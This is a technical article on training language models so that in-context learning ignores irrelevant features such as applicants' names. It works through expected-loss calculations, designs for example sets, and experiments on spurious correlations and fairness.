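Suppose the employer adds two CVs to the six in the prompt. Brenda has seven years in tax accounting and is qualified, while Basil has worked only in sales and is not. The rule that names starting with A mean qualified and names starting with B mean not qualified now fits seven of the eight examples. A model that uses only names, and matches its confidence to the share of examples the rule fits, would give a probability of 7/8 to the label the rule predicts for the query and 1/8 to the other.

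If the query comes from the same files as the examples, its name will also match its label about seven times in eight. The expected loss is then

−(7/8) ln(7/8) − (1/8) ln(1/8) = 0.377.

This is far better than the 0.693 that a model gets by guessing, so following names helps the model. Ordinary meta-training has the same effect whenever its data contain such a link, because it draws the context examples and the query from the same dataset. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that better methods might teach models to cope when it doesn't hold.

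Now suppose the developer chooses the query's name by coin toss. Beth is qualified, but the model gives that answer a probability of only 1/8, for a loss of 2.079. If the same CV has the name Anna, the probability is 7/8 and the loss is 0.134. The average of the two is

−(1/2) ln(7/8) − (1/2) ln(1/8) = 1.106.

Following names is now much worse than guessing, and training will push the model away from it. With a confidence of 7/8, following names beats guessing only if the name matches the label in more than about 71 percent of queries. But a less confident model could beat guessing with a weaker link. If names matched 60 percent of the time, a model that gave the matching label a probability of 0.6 would have a loss of 0.673, slightly lower than the loss from guessing. To remove the incentive, the developer has to make the query's name independent of its label.

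A real model would also read the rest of the CV, which makes the incentives smaller. Suppose that judging by the qualifications gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and that the model treats the name as a separate piece of evidence. The expected losses would be:

| What the model uses | Query's name matches its label 7 times in 8 | Query's name chosen by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
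| Name only | 0.377 | 1.106 |
| Qualifications only | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Both | 0.201 | 0.515 |

Using the name as well as the qualifications lowers the loss by 0.124 nats when the link holds in the query and raises it by 0.190 nats when it does not. These differences shrink as the qualifications become clearer. If the certificate alone determines the answer, a model can predict it with certainty whatever the name, and it learns almost nothing about names from the prompt. The training data should therefore include borderline applicants, although their correct labels are the hardest to determine.

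The developer also has to decide which answers count towards the loss. Scoring only the last answer, as Min and colleagues did, avoids rewarding the model for following names. Some training programs also score the labels of the context examples, to get more out of each sequence. In the employer's eight examples the names predict the labels, so scoring those labels would reward the model for following names seven or eight times for every query that discourages it. Inserting separate queries between the context examples also avoids this problem, and experimenters have tried it together with permuted inputs.

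### Three ways to build a set of examples

The simplest design uses a balanced set of eight context examples. The developer gives two of the four qualified applicants names from group A and the other two names from group B, then does the same for the four unqualified applicants. The query gets a name from either group at random. Because the name's group doesn't predict who is qualified, the model can only learn the task from the qualifications.

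Balanced sets counteract prejudice in the model's weights. Suppose a model cannot tell from the CV whether an applicant is qualified, so it gives group A applicants a 70 percent chance of being qualified and group B applicants a 30 percent chance. On balanced queries its expected loss is 0.780, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every applicant a 50 percent chance, so training will weaken the association between group and qualification.

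Balanced sets do much less to stop a model from using patterns in the prompt. A model might ignore names in each balanced set only because they don't predict the labels there. Given the employer's original prompt, in which names predict the labels perfectly, the same model could still use them. On balanced sets, it would have exactly the same loss as a model that always ignores names, so training can't favour that model.

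Assigning names by coin toss works slightly better in this respect than exact balancing. In about 7 percent of sets with eight examples, at least seven names will line up with the labels by chance, in one direction or the other. Because the query's name is still random, these few sets discourage the model from following the pattern.

The second design deliberately creates misleading sets, in which names predict the labels among the context examples but are independent of the label in the query. Following names had a loss of 1.106 in this case. The developer should make group A the qualified group in half of the sets and group B in the other half, so that the model learns not to rely on the link in either direction.

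The strength of the link between names and labels should also vary. If names always matched the labels in seven of the eight examples while qualifications matched in all eight, the model could succeed by relying on whichever feature has no exceptions. That strategy would fail on the employer's first prompt, where names had no exceptions either, so in some misleading sets names should match the labels in all eight examples.

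However, when the name is perfectly linked to the answer, the prompt contains no evidence that the name is the wrong feature to use. The model's weights must already encode which feature to ignore, so part of what it learns in training is a fact about names, not a general skill of spotting irrelevant features. If the misleading feature is always a first name, nothing in the loss trains the model to ignore home towns or page layouts, though it might generalize to them anyway.

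Going further and giving every query a name that contradicts the pattern would be a mistake, because it would reward the model for using the name in reverse. A model that gave a probability of 7/8 to the opposite of what the name suggests would have a loss of only 0.134. The researchers who planted shortcuts in prompts used such queries for testing, where they work well because they show clearly which feature a model follows.

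A model could also do well on misleading sets by ignoring the context examples. It knows from pretraining what a bookkeeper needs, so it could judge Beth's CV without looking at the other applicants. The false pattern would then not affect it, but it would also have become worse at learning from examples. Results in *MetaICL* suggest that this risk is real. When the training and test tasks were both question answering, a model trained without context examples scored 45.7, almost as high as the 46.0 of the model trained with them.

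Symbol tuning can prevent this. If the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model has to learn from the examples which symbol means qualified. But without an instruction, the examples may not define the task. If all the "foo" applicants are qualified and also have names beginning with A, "foo" could mean either. An instruction such as "sort the applicants by their qualifications" specifies the relevant feature, and the model still has to learn the symbols from the examples. Symbol tuning produced some of its largest gains on prompts with an instruction and arbitrary labels.

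The third design uses contrast tasks, in which the name decides the answer. The developer could ask the model to sort the same eight CVs into two groups by the first letter of the name, which makes the qualifications the irrelevant feature. Without such tasks, the model could reach a low loss by ignoring every name, which would make it worse at tasks that depend on names, such as choosing the right form of address in a letter. Contrast tasks reward the model for working out whether the name matters in each task.

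The contrast tasks need to make clear which feature matters. Suppose the name is the right rule in one out of ten training prompts where names and qualifications fit the examples equally well. The model with the lowest loss will then assign a 10 percent probability to the name-based answer in every such prompt, including the employer's. To avoid this, each contrast task should include an instruction, meaningful labels or a few examples in which names and qualifications disagree. A particularly clean version uses the same CVs twice with different instructions, so that only the instruction indicates which feature to use.

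A training set would probably combine all three designs. Balanced sets weaken stored associations, misleading sets teach the model to resist patterns in the prompt, and contrast tasks preserve its ability to use names when it should. These roles follow from the loss, but no published experiment seems to have compared the three designs in a large pretrained language model, so the best proportions are unknown.

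### From the design to a training run

The developer first chooses irrelevant features, such as names, rather than necessary ones, such as the word "not". It makes sense to concentrate on features the model tends to use, and the forum post *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a simple way to find them. It finetuned a language model to tell Spanish computer code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose. The model classified these by language, which suggests that language is in some sense a stronger feature for it than the difference between code and prose. A developer could use the same method to compare names, home towns and page layouts with qualifications, one at a time, and spend most of the training on those the model favors over qualifications.

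Related features also tend to appear together. If the developer changes a name from Adam to Bella but leaves "Mr" and "he" in the CV, the text still indicates the applicant's gender and now contradicts itself. In each variant, the developer should change every sign of group membership that has no bearing on the job. Some features, such as a university that mainly admits one group, may indicate both the applicant's group and their qualifications. Before training begins, the developer needs to decide whether to treat those features as relevant.

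The next step is to write the cases. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to generate prompts that test for discrimination in a wide range of decisions, including some for which nobody had yet used such models. A developer could generate training tasks the same way, covering loans, housing and school places as well as jobs. Each case would have a blank for the name. The developer would use a written rule about qualifications to set the correct label before adding the name, so that the name could not influence the label. Labels copied from a recruiter's old files would defeat this purpose, because names may have influenced the recruiter's decisions.

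The developer can make the query's name exactly independent of its label by using every set twice, once with a group A name in the query and once with a group B name, while keeping the correct answer the same. The developer needs to balance the context examples separately from the query. If seven context examples and a query together contained exactly two of each combination of name and label, the model could find the answer by counting which combination appears only once in the context.

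Leaks of this kind are easy to overlook. Before running their main experiments, Chen and colleagues found that models did well on a test of factual knowledge partly by favouring answers that had already appeared in the context, so they removed items until each answer made up less than 2.5 percent of a task. For names, an easy check is to train a simple classifier that is given only the names and the labels in the context, without the qualifications. If it predicts the answers to the queries better than chance in the balanced and misleading sets, there is a leak.

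The developer then has to mix in ordinary data, because training on one narrow kind of prompt can damage other abilities. Symbol tuning lowered the accuracy of the smallest Flan-PaLM model, which has 8 billion weights, from 63.9 to 57.6 percent on prompts with normal labels and instructions. The larger models improved slightly on the same prompts, and their results on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about one point.

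In the longer version of the symbol tuning paper, Wei and colleagues mixed symbol data with ordinary instruction data in different proportions. A 16 percent share of symbol data was enough to change the results considerably on most prompts, and larger shares added little. But the models kept getting better at following flipped labels as the share rose. By analogy, a small share of names data might be enough to change a model's behaviour when it has no strong expectations, while a firm association in the weights might take much more to change. This is only an analogy, since flipped labels test whether a model follows its examples, while misleading sets train it to resist part of what the examples suggest.

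The number of tasks also matters. Symbol tuning on only one or two datasets improved results on prompts with arbitrary labels but harmed them on prompts with normal ones. More datasets generally helped, though with diminishing returns. Most of the change came in the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and the largest model got worse after 1,000. A developer would do better to save the model at regular intervals and test each version than to keep only the last one. Min and colleagues' whole run took 4.5 hours on eight graphics processors, but a current large model would need far more computing power, and prompts full of examples take more computation to process because they are long.

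Finally, the developer has to set some material aside before training to be able to tell whether the model has learned a general lesson or memorised its examples. Min and colleagues used separate datasets for training and testing, and reported separate results for subjects absent from training. Chen and colleagues grouped similar tasks and never split a group between training and testing. Wei and colleagues held out about 270,000 symbols for testing and made them look different from the training symbols, with five-digit numbers where training had used shorter ones.

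A names experiment would need to hold out both tasks and names. Testing new names on familiar tasks shows whether the model has only memorised a list of names to ignore, while testing familiar names on new tasks shows whether it has only memorised how to judge bookkeepers. The hardest test uses new names on new tasks. It is also the most important, because an employer will rarely have the same applicants or vacancy that the developer used in training. The held-out names should include whole groups left out of training, since a model that has learned to treat English men's and women's names alike may still react to Turkish or Nigerian ones.

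To judge the method, the developer should repeat the training with different selections of tasks and names. When Min and colleagues chose their training tasks at random ten times, the results differed noticeably between selections. The developer should also build the test prompts in different ways, because many applications pick the context examples most similar to the query, while all these methods train on random ones.

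## Has training of this kind worked in experiments?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that meta-trains a pretrained language model to ignore names. The closest test trained a small transformer from random weights on pictures of birds. The model learned to ignore the backgrounds in its training pictures, but a stronger background signal still misled it. Other experiments have tested parts of the idea on pretrained models, using different irrelevant features such as the order of the context examples.

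### Birds and backgrounds

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues reported the bird experiment in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that other researchers built to contain a spurious correlation, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In the test pictures, the background has no link to the type of bird, so the model should ignore it, just as it should ignore the name on a CV.

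Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose the context examples so that 10 percent of each type of bird came from a minority group. A model that classified pictures chosen this way by background alone would be right 90 percent of the time but wrong on every picture in the minority groups.

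Average accuracy can hide such a failure, so they measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. A model that follows only the background scores zero. In the employer's case, the four groups would be qualified and unqualified applicants with names from group A or group B. If the model kept rejecting qualified applicants from group B, worst-group accuracy would be low even if such applicants were rare.

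The transformer had 80 million weights and took embeddings of the pictures as input. A separate image model with fixed weights, DINOv2, produced each embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarises one picture. The transformer trained on 2 million sequences of up to 512 embeddings with their labels, and it had to predict each label from everything before it. In testing, the context examples came from the training pictures and the query from the test pictures, with all four groups equally likely.

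This ordinary method failed in two ways. The transformer ignored the context, and its worst-group accuracy was about the same with 512 context examples as with two. Every training sequence had the same task, so the transformer could store in its weights what a waterbird looks like. It also relied on the background, and so did considerably better on the majority groups than on the worst group. The training queries came from the same source as the context examples, so relying on the background reduced the loss.

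### Two changes to the training data

Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the 768 numbers in the embeddings to stop the transformer from memorising the task. They used the same order for every embedding in a sequence and a new order for each sequence, so a number that helped to identify waterbirds might be in position 12 in one sequence and position 500 in the next. The transformer therefore had to work out from the context examples which numbers mattered. With shuffling, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9 percent with four context examples to 92.6 percent with 512.

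A developer probably could not do the same with a pretrained language model, because shuffling the words of a CV would make it unreadable and waste what the model learned in pretraining. The nearest practical equivalent is probably symbol tuning, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

The other change was to use misleading sets, in which the background still matched the label in 90 percent of the context examples but the queries came equally often from all four groups. When Harutyunyan and colleagues balanced only the last query and still scored the labels of the context examples, the transformer did much better at the full context length. With shorter contexts, it did about as badly as under the ordinary method, because most of the loss still rewarded it for using the background.

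Scoring only the last query would avoid this but make training slow, so they put a separate balanced query after every context example and scored only these queries. They changed the transformer's attention, which lets each item in a sequence use information from earlier ones, so that no later item could use information from a query. They also numbered the positions as if the queries were not there. The model therefore answers each query as if it had seen only the context examples before it, and one pass through a sequence yields up to 512 scored answers.

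On Waterbirds, balanced queries made no clear difference once the embeddings were shuffled, because DINOv2's embeddings represent birds much better than backgrounds. A simple classifier trained on 512 examples identified the type of bird with about 95 percent accuracy but the background with only about 65 percent. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the embedding if the background was water and subtracting it if the background was land, or the reverse. They made this list as large in magnitude as the average embedding, and the simple classifier could then identify the background every time.

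They also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of face photos. The task was to tell whether a person is blond, and the irrelevant feature was the person's sex. Only 5 percent of the context examples were blond men. This test is closer to the CV case because the irrelevant feature is a fact about a person.

### How it compares with standard methods

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the transformer with three standard methods. Nearest neighbour gives the query the label of the most similar context example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to train a classifier, by making its average error on the examples as small as possible. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) reduces the error on whichever group currently has the largest one, so it needs to know the group of every example. They trained a new ERM and GroupDRO classifier on the context examples of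 each test sequence, while the transformer's weights stayed the same. With 512 context examples, worst-group accuracy in percent was:

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA (faces) | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| Transformer, shuffled embeddings | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| Transformer, balanced queries | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 | 86.9 |
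| Transformer, both changes | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4 | 71.2 | 37.8 | 86.5 |
| ERM | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

The result was clearest for the faces. Neither change did much alone, but together they raised worst-group accuracy from 26 to 68 percent, ahead of every standard method. Apparently the transformer had to learn to use the context before it could learn from balanced queries which feature to ignore there. A larger transformer, with 120 million weights, reached only 55.5 percent in the same experiment, and its results varied a lot between runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect this is because they had tuned the training settings for the smaller one.

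The transformer's lead was largest when the context was short. On Waterbirds-severe with 16 context examples, its worst-group accuracy was 76 percent, while all three standard methods were below 4 percent. With minority groups making up 10 percent of examples, fewer than two of the 16 would come from them, so the context contains almost no evidence that the background is unreliable. The transformer must have learned this in training. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the transformer had trained on millions of sequences from the same task, with the background of every picture known, while the other methods had only the context. But an employer with six CVs in a prompt would need a model that had already learned which features to ignore.

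MultiNLI, the only test with text, was less informative. The task was to decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first. The supposedly irrelevant feature was whether the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which are more common in contradictions. Both changes together gave 87.7 percent, about the same as ERM. Two context examples were enough for 85.8 percent, so the transformer seems to have learned little from the other 510. The feature is also a poor stand-in for a name, because adding "no" to a sentence can turn it into a contradiction. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, it looks more necessary than irrelevant.

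Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained a transformer on contexts in which all four groups were equally common, like the balanced sets described earlier. With shuffled embeddings and 128 context examples, it scored 90.4 percent on Waterbirds, about the same as a transformer trained on misleading contexts with balanced queries scored at that length. But the test contexts were balanced too, so the result doesn't show how such a transformer would handle a context with an accidental pattern.

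### Does the transformer learn to ignore irrelevant features in general?

The transformer trained on Waterbirds had learned some general skills. When Harutyunyan and colleagues swapped the two labels, its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points overall and 5 in the worst group, so it was inferring the meaning of the labels from the context. On new tasks without a spurious correlation, where it had to tell apart kinds of amphibians and mammals, its accuracy was 98.5 percent.

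However, it had not learned to spot irrelevant features. On Waterbirds-severe, where the background signal was much stronger than in its training data, it followed the background completely, scoring 100 percent on the majority groups and 0 percent on the minority groups.

Harutyunyan and colleagues suspected that the transformer had only learned to ignore the particular background information in the original embeddings. To check, they tested it on classifying the backgrounds instead of the birds, in contexts where the type of bird gave no clue. It was right 58.5 percent of the time. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because even the simple classifier scored only about 65 percent. They also tried to read the background from the transformer's internal representation of the query at each layer. The background became harder to recover towards the last layer in the transformer trained with both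 changes, but not in the ordinary one. If training against names worked the same way, it would need contrast tasks to keep the model from losing information about names.

A transformer that trains on many tasks, each with its own irrelevant features, might learn something more general. Harutyunyan and colleagues created such tasks from iNaturalist, a large collection of pictures of plants and animals. For each sequence, they picked two of 191 categories and up to 199 of the 768 numbers in the picture embeddings. In 10 percent of the context examples from each category, they replaced those numbers with the ones from a picture in the other category, so the numbers usually indicated the correct label but sometimes the wrong one. They did the same to half of the queries. They trained the transformer on 4 million such sequences and kept 48 categories for testing.

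The best version included two further changes. Each context example gave the picture's group as well as its label, and a quarter of the queries repeated an earlier context example, so the transformer could answer by finding the earlier copy and reading off its label. Researchers have linked the parts of a transformer that do this, called induction heads, to in-context learning. With the repeats, training typically started to make progress after about 3,000 steps instead of 10,000.

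On the held-out categories, this version answered 99.1 percent of minority-group queries correctly, but ERM reached 98.4 percent, so these irrelevant features can't have been very misleading. Waterbirds was a harder test, because the transformer had never trained on its pictures or on backgrounds as an irrelevant feature. With 256 context examples, its worst-group accuracy was 92.2 percent, about the same as that of a transformer trained on Waterbirds itself and higher than GroupDRO's 89.8 percent. When the groups weren't stated, it still reached 91.1 percent. This is the best evidence so far that training a model to ignore some irrelevant features can teach it to ignore a different one.

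On Waterbirds-severe, the same transformer scored 2.3 percent, while GroupDRO scored 78.6 percent. Harutyunyan and colleagues increased the added signal step by step and found that the transformer performed well until the signal reached about 40 percent of the size of the average embedding. They suggest that the transformer had specialised in the kind of irrelevant feature they had created for training. For reasons they could not explain, a version trained without shuffling did much better on Waterbirds-severe, at about 64 percent, although its results varied widely between runs.

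CVs also vary in how strongly they signal an applicant's group. A first name alone may be a weak signal, while a name combined with a title, pronouns and a women's football club is a strong one. Nobody has tested whether language models behave like this transformer, but if they do, training on first names alone might fail on a CV with all of these signals.

### Adapting to a setting instead of ignoring it

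Context examples can also help without labels. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of pictures that all came from one setting, such as one person's handwriting. For each picture, the transformer had to predict the label from that picture and the earlier ones, whose labels it never saw. They tested the transformers on new settings, such as other people's handwriting.

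A transformer trained on sequences of examples recognised handwritten characters with 78.7 percent accuracy without context and 87.2 percent after 25 pictures from the same writer. On its worst writer, accuracy rose from 59.8 to 69.3 percent. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which can't use context, scored 79.3 percent on average and 59.0 percent on its worst writer. Context did not help the transformer detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Its accuracy was 92.0 percent without context and 90.8 percent with 100 pictures. But ERM reached only 68.6 percent, and a transformer of the same design trained without context reached 50.1 percent. Training on sequences had evidently improved the features the transformer used even when it saw a single picture.

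Gupta and colleagues explain how context can make a model rely less on an irrelevant feature with a small example. Suppose that

y = α·x₁ + β·m₂ + noise,

where x₁ is a property of the individual case and m₂ is the average of a second property, x₂, in the setting. A pupil's exam result might depend on how much the pupil studies (x₁) and on the average family income at the school (m₂), but not on the income of the pupil's own family (x₂). A model that only sees x₁ and x₂ will use the pupil's family income as a substitute for the school's average. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, it will also give the wrong weight to studying. A model that sees other pupils from the same school can estimate the average and give the pupil's own family income no weight at all. In their calculation they supplied the averages directly, so it shows what such a model could learn, not that a transformer will learn it.

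But this method teaches a model to adapt to a setting, which is not always desirable. In Gupta and colleagues' theory, as the context gets longer, the predictions approach the best possible ones for that setting. If the task is to predict the decisions of a biased recruiter at a particular firm, the best predictions use the applicant's name. Gupta and colleagues warn that models which learn from context might focus on harmful spurious correlations. They left settings that differ in such correlations to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the method helps or hurts in those settings.

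### Learning fair answers from biased tables

One experiment did train a model to correct for a biased recruiter, but with tables instead of text. For *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) generated about 1.5 million artificial datasets from random networks of causes and effects. In each dataset, a protected attribute with two values, standing for something like sex or race, could influence the other columns and the outcome. They then recalculated the outcomes with that influence removed. The transformer was given context examples with the biased outcomes but was trained to predict the fair outcome for the query, even when the pattern in the examples suggested a different answer.

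Robertson and colleagues then applied the model, without further training, to real data on law school admissions and census incomes. Changing the protected attribute altered the average predicted probability by less than 0.01 on both datasets, and accuracy stayed close to that of an uncorrected version. For individuals, the change was always below 0.05 on the law school data but reached almost 0.2 on the census data. These figures depend on assumptions about which columns influence which, because nobody can observe what the same person's record would be with a different race.

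The user has to specify which column holds the protected attribute, and the transformer corrects for that column only. When Robertson and colleagues used it to remove the effect of race from the law school predictions, the predictions became more strongly correlated with sex. The transformer also needs a fair amount of data. On artificial test datasets, most of the large errors occurred with fewer than 250 rows, and most prompts contain far fewer examples than that.

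The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the protected attribute and the outcome. In tests that violated this assumption, the transformer behaved like an ordinary classifier. The assumption could easily fail for names, since parents' education may affect both the name they choose and their child's later career. *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* analyzes theoretically how such hidden factors bias what transformers learn in context.

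When the protected attribute affected the outcome only directly, averaging an ordinary model's predictions over both values of the attribute was simpler than the special training and worked better. An employer could do something similar by running each CV through the model with a name from each group and averaging the results.

### Tests on pretrained language models

The closest experiment on pretrained language models concerns the order of the context examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, finetuned Llama 3 8B on prompts from 13 tasks and tested it on four others. During training, a second network looked for the order of the context examples that would give the language model the largest loss. The language model then trained on that order, and the two networks kept improving against each other. The scores measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer, on a scale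 up to 100. For the worst order, they tried every possible order for each query and kept the lowest score. With four context examples, the results were:

| Training | Average over all orders | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on prompts with examples | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| The same, with the examples shuffled at random | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| The same, with the hardest orders | 63.1 | 39.6 |

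Randomly shuffling the examples hardly helped, while training on the hardest orders improved both the average and the worst-order scores. Even the best training left a gap of more than 23 points between the two. The earlier experiments on in-context tuning found a much larger benefit from random examples, but they compared the trained model with an untrained one. Here even the weakest model had already been finetuned on prompts with examples. If names work like order, assigning them at random might leave a model vulnerable to the few most misleading combinations, and a developer might do better to search for those and train on them.

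*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the case of accidental patterns in the examples. The researchers first had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, answer multiple-choice questions with its reasoning written out. Then they added a user's remark suggesting an answer, and finetuned the model to give its original response anyway. The suggested answer was random, like a name chosen by coin toss, so the model had no reason to learn to avoid it.

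They then tested the model on new tasks with eight other cues. One was the black square that Chua and Evans later used to test reasoning models. Before training, GPT-3.5 chose the wrong answer next to the square 52 percentage points more often than it did without the square. After training, the difference fell to 21 points. It fell to 34 points in a control model given the same amount of extra training on its own ordinary responses, so not all of the improvement came from learning to ignore suggestions.

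For the eight cues together, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 points in the control. But the model's tendency to choose between two texts based on their order barely changed, falling from 51 points to 49. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no added text that the model could learn to ignore. A name is also part of the CV rather than added text, so it may be closer to this failure than to the black square.

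A similar experiment with pictures had a larger effect but also a clear drawback. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations from questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For example, an umbrella in a sunny scene may lead a model to say that it is raining. They finetuned the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on artificial pictures with some of these misleading features and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, although the test covered only about 25 of the correlations.

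However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 percent. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models need such shortcuts to perform normally. Another possible reason is that the model learned to avoid the most obvious answer instead of learning to ignore the misleading feature, because that feature always pointed to a wrong answer in the training pictures.

None of these experiments trained a language model on prompts in which an irrelevant feature matches the labels of the context examples but doesn't predict the query's label. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a transformer on such sequences, but it had no earlier associations with birds or backgrounds for training to overcome, whereas a pretrained language model has many associations with names. Researchers don't seem to have tried this training even with simpler features of a text, such as its length or punctuation, although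 work by Si and colleagues and by Schoch and Ji provides suitable test prompts for both.

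## Would the lesson carry over to new features, tasks and prompts?

A developer can train on only some names, irrelevant features and tasks, and employers will use others. Many prompts also contain no examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether training a language model to ignore names carries over to new names, features or tasks, or to prompts without examples. The closest evidence comes from small transformers that learn mathematical rules from examples and from language models finetuned for translation and similar tasks.

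### New names

New names are probably the easiest case. Most first names appear in a model's pretraining data, and names that occur in similar sentences tend to have similar internal representations, so training on a few thousand names should affect how the model treats others. Symbol tuning supports this somewhat, because it improved results even with symbols that were not used in training.

The argument is weaker for rare names. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested the extreme case, a word that the model knows nothing about. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in pretraining. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the noun and the adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random numbers, so that only word position showed which was which. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could still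 tell the noun from the adjective using the internal representations of BERT, an older type of language model. By the end of pretraining, the model had come to depend on knowing the words, and the classifier's accuracy had fallen to chance.

They also finetuned GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step they replaced about 10 percent of the tokens with random embeddings, then restored the originals. The model became much better at completing simple logical arguments about a term with a random embedding, while ordinary finetuning on the same text left its accuracy low. A developer could replace names with random embeddings during meta-training. These carry no information about sex or ethnicity, so the model would have to judge an applicant by the rest of the CV.

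But handling unknown names well is different from ignoring familiar ones. Anand and colleagues used a related method to train small models that, as intended, relied on context for rare words but kept using what they knew about common ones. A language model might likewise judge an applicant with an invented name fairly and still rate Beth lower because of her name, so the training would need to include real names as well.

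### Irrelevant features absent from training

Transfer to new features is more doubtful. The transformer in the bird experiment failed when the background signal was strong, even after training on many artificial irrelevant features. Training GPT-3.5 to resist a user's suggestions reduced the influence of some other cues far more than others.

A theoretical result suggests why a lesson about one feature may not spread to the next. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated how well a simplified transformer learns from context when its test tasks differ from its training tasks. Each task is a rule of the form

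y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + noise,

where the x's are the d features of a case and the coefficients w determine how much each feature matters. All the context examples follow the same rule, and the model has to infer it and apply it to the query. A feature is irrelevant to a task if its coefficient is zero.

A covariance matrix, C, records how much the coefficients vary from task to task. If they vary independently, the matrix contains just one number for each feature, the variance of its coefficient. The coefficients average zero across tasks, so a feature that hardly ever matters has a variance near zero. The model's error on test tasks has two parts, and only one of them depends on which features matter in training and which in testing. Letey and colleagues call it the misalignment error:

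e = (1/d) · tr(C_test · K).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix K depends on the training tasks, the noise, and the numbers of tasks, training sequences and context examples. It works like a list of penalties, high for features that varied little in importance during training and low for those that varied a lot. Letey and colleagues proved this ordering for large training sets and checked it numerically for smaller ones.

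To build intuition, they replace K with a simpler matrix, the inverse of C_train. Suppose there are two features, qualifications and name, whose coefficients have variances of 1 and 0.1 in training. The penalties are then 1 and 10. If the test tasks depend only on qualifications, with a coefficient variance of 1, the misalignment is (1 × 1 + 0 × 10)/2 = 0.5. If they depend only on names, with the same variance, it is (0 × 1 + 1 × 10)/2 = 5.

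In this setting, learning to ignore names means learning that the name's coefficient is usually close to zero. That should protect the model against chance patterns in short prompts, but cause larger errors when the name does matter. The home town has its own coefficient, so learning to ignore names doesn't change how the model treats home towns. This application to irrelevant features is an inference, because Letey and colleagues studied tasks in general. A pretrained language model might do better, because it has learned from text that names and home towns are both facts about a person's background.

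The formula comes from a simplified transformer, but it also predicted the errors of an ordinary two-layer transformer on rules with 20 features. When Letey and colleagues varied the test tasks, the rank correlation between the misalignment error and the transformer's actual error was 0.99, where 1 means an identical ordering of the test tasks. The simpler formula with the inverse of C_train reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from comparing which features matter in training and in testing.

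### New tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how many tasks a model needs to train on before it can learn new ones from context. They trained transformers on rules of the same form, with eight features and up to 16 context examples. They limited the number of different rules in training and tested the transformers on new ones.

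A transformer trained on up to about 64 rules behaved as if every new sequence had to follow one of them, so it did well on those rules and badly on new ones. When trained on 32,768 rules, it did about as well on new rules as ridge regression, the best possible method for this problem. More training sequences per rule moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 rules, but closer to it when the number of rules was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768.

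The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled. It was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, for a smaller transformer. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

If names training works the same way, a developer who has only a few tasks could do harm by adding more CVs to each. Later theoretical work also finds that long training can be a problem. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds that even above the threshold, a model first learns a general solution and later replaces it with one specific to its training tasks. The general solution lasts longer when the training tasks are more diverse.

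How much the training tasks differ matters as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* The coefficients of a rule with ten features define a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the researchers trained each transformer only on rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When the maximum angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers learned new rules inside the training range but did worse on those outside it. Above 120 degrees, they learned all rules about equally well, including those that pointed almost the opposite way. With noisy data, the maximum angle had to be about 135 degrees.

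However, most directions in ten dimensions are roughly at right angles to any given one. Rules within 120 degrees make up about 94 percent of the total, and rules within 135 degrees make up more than 99 percent. So the transformers extrapolated to very different rules only after training on nearly the whole range.

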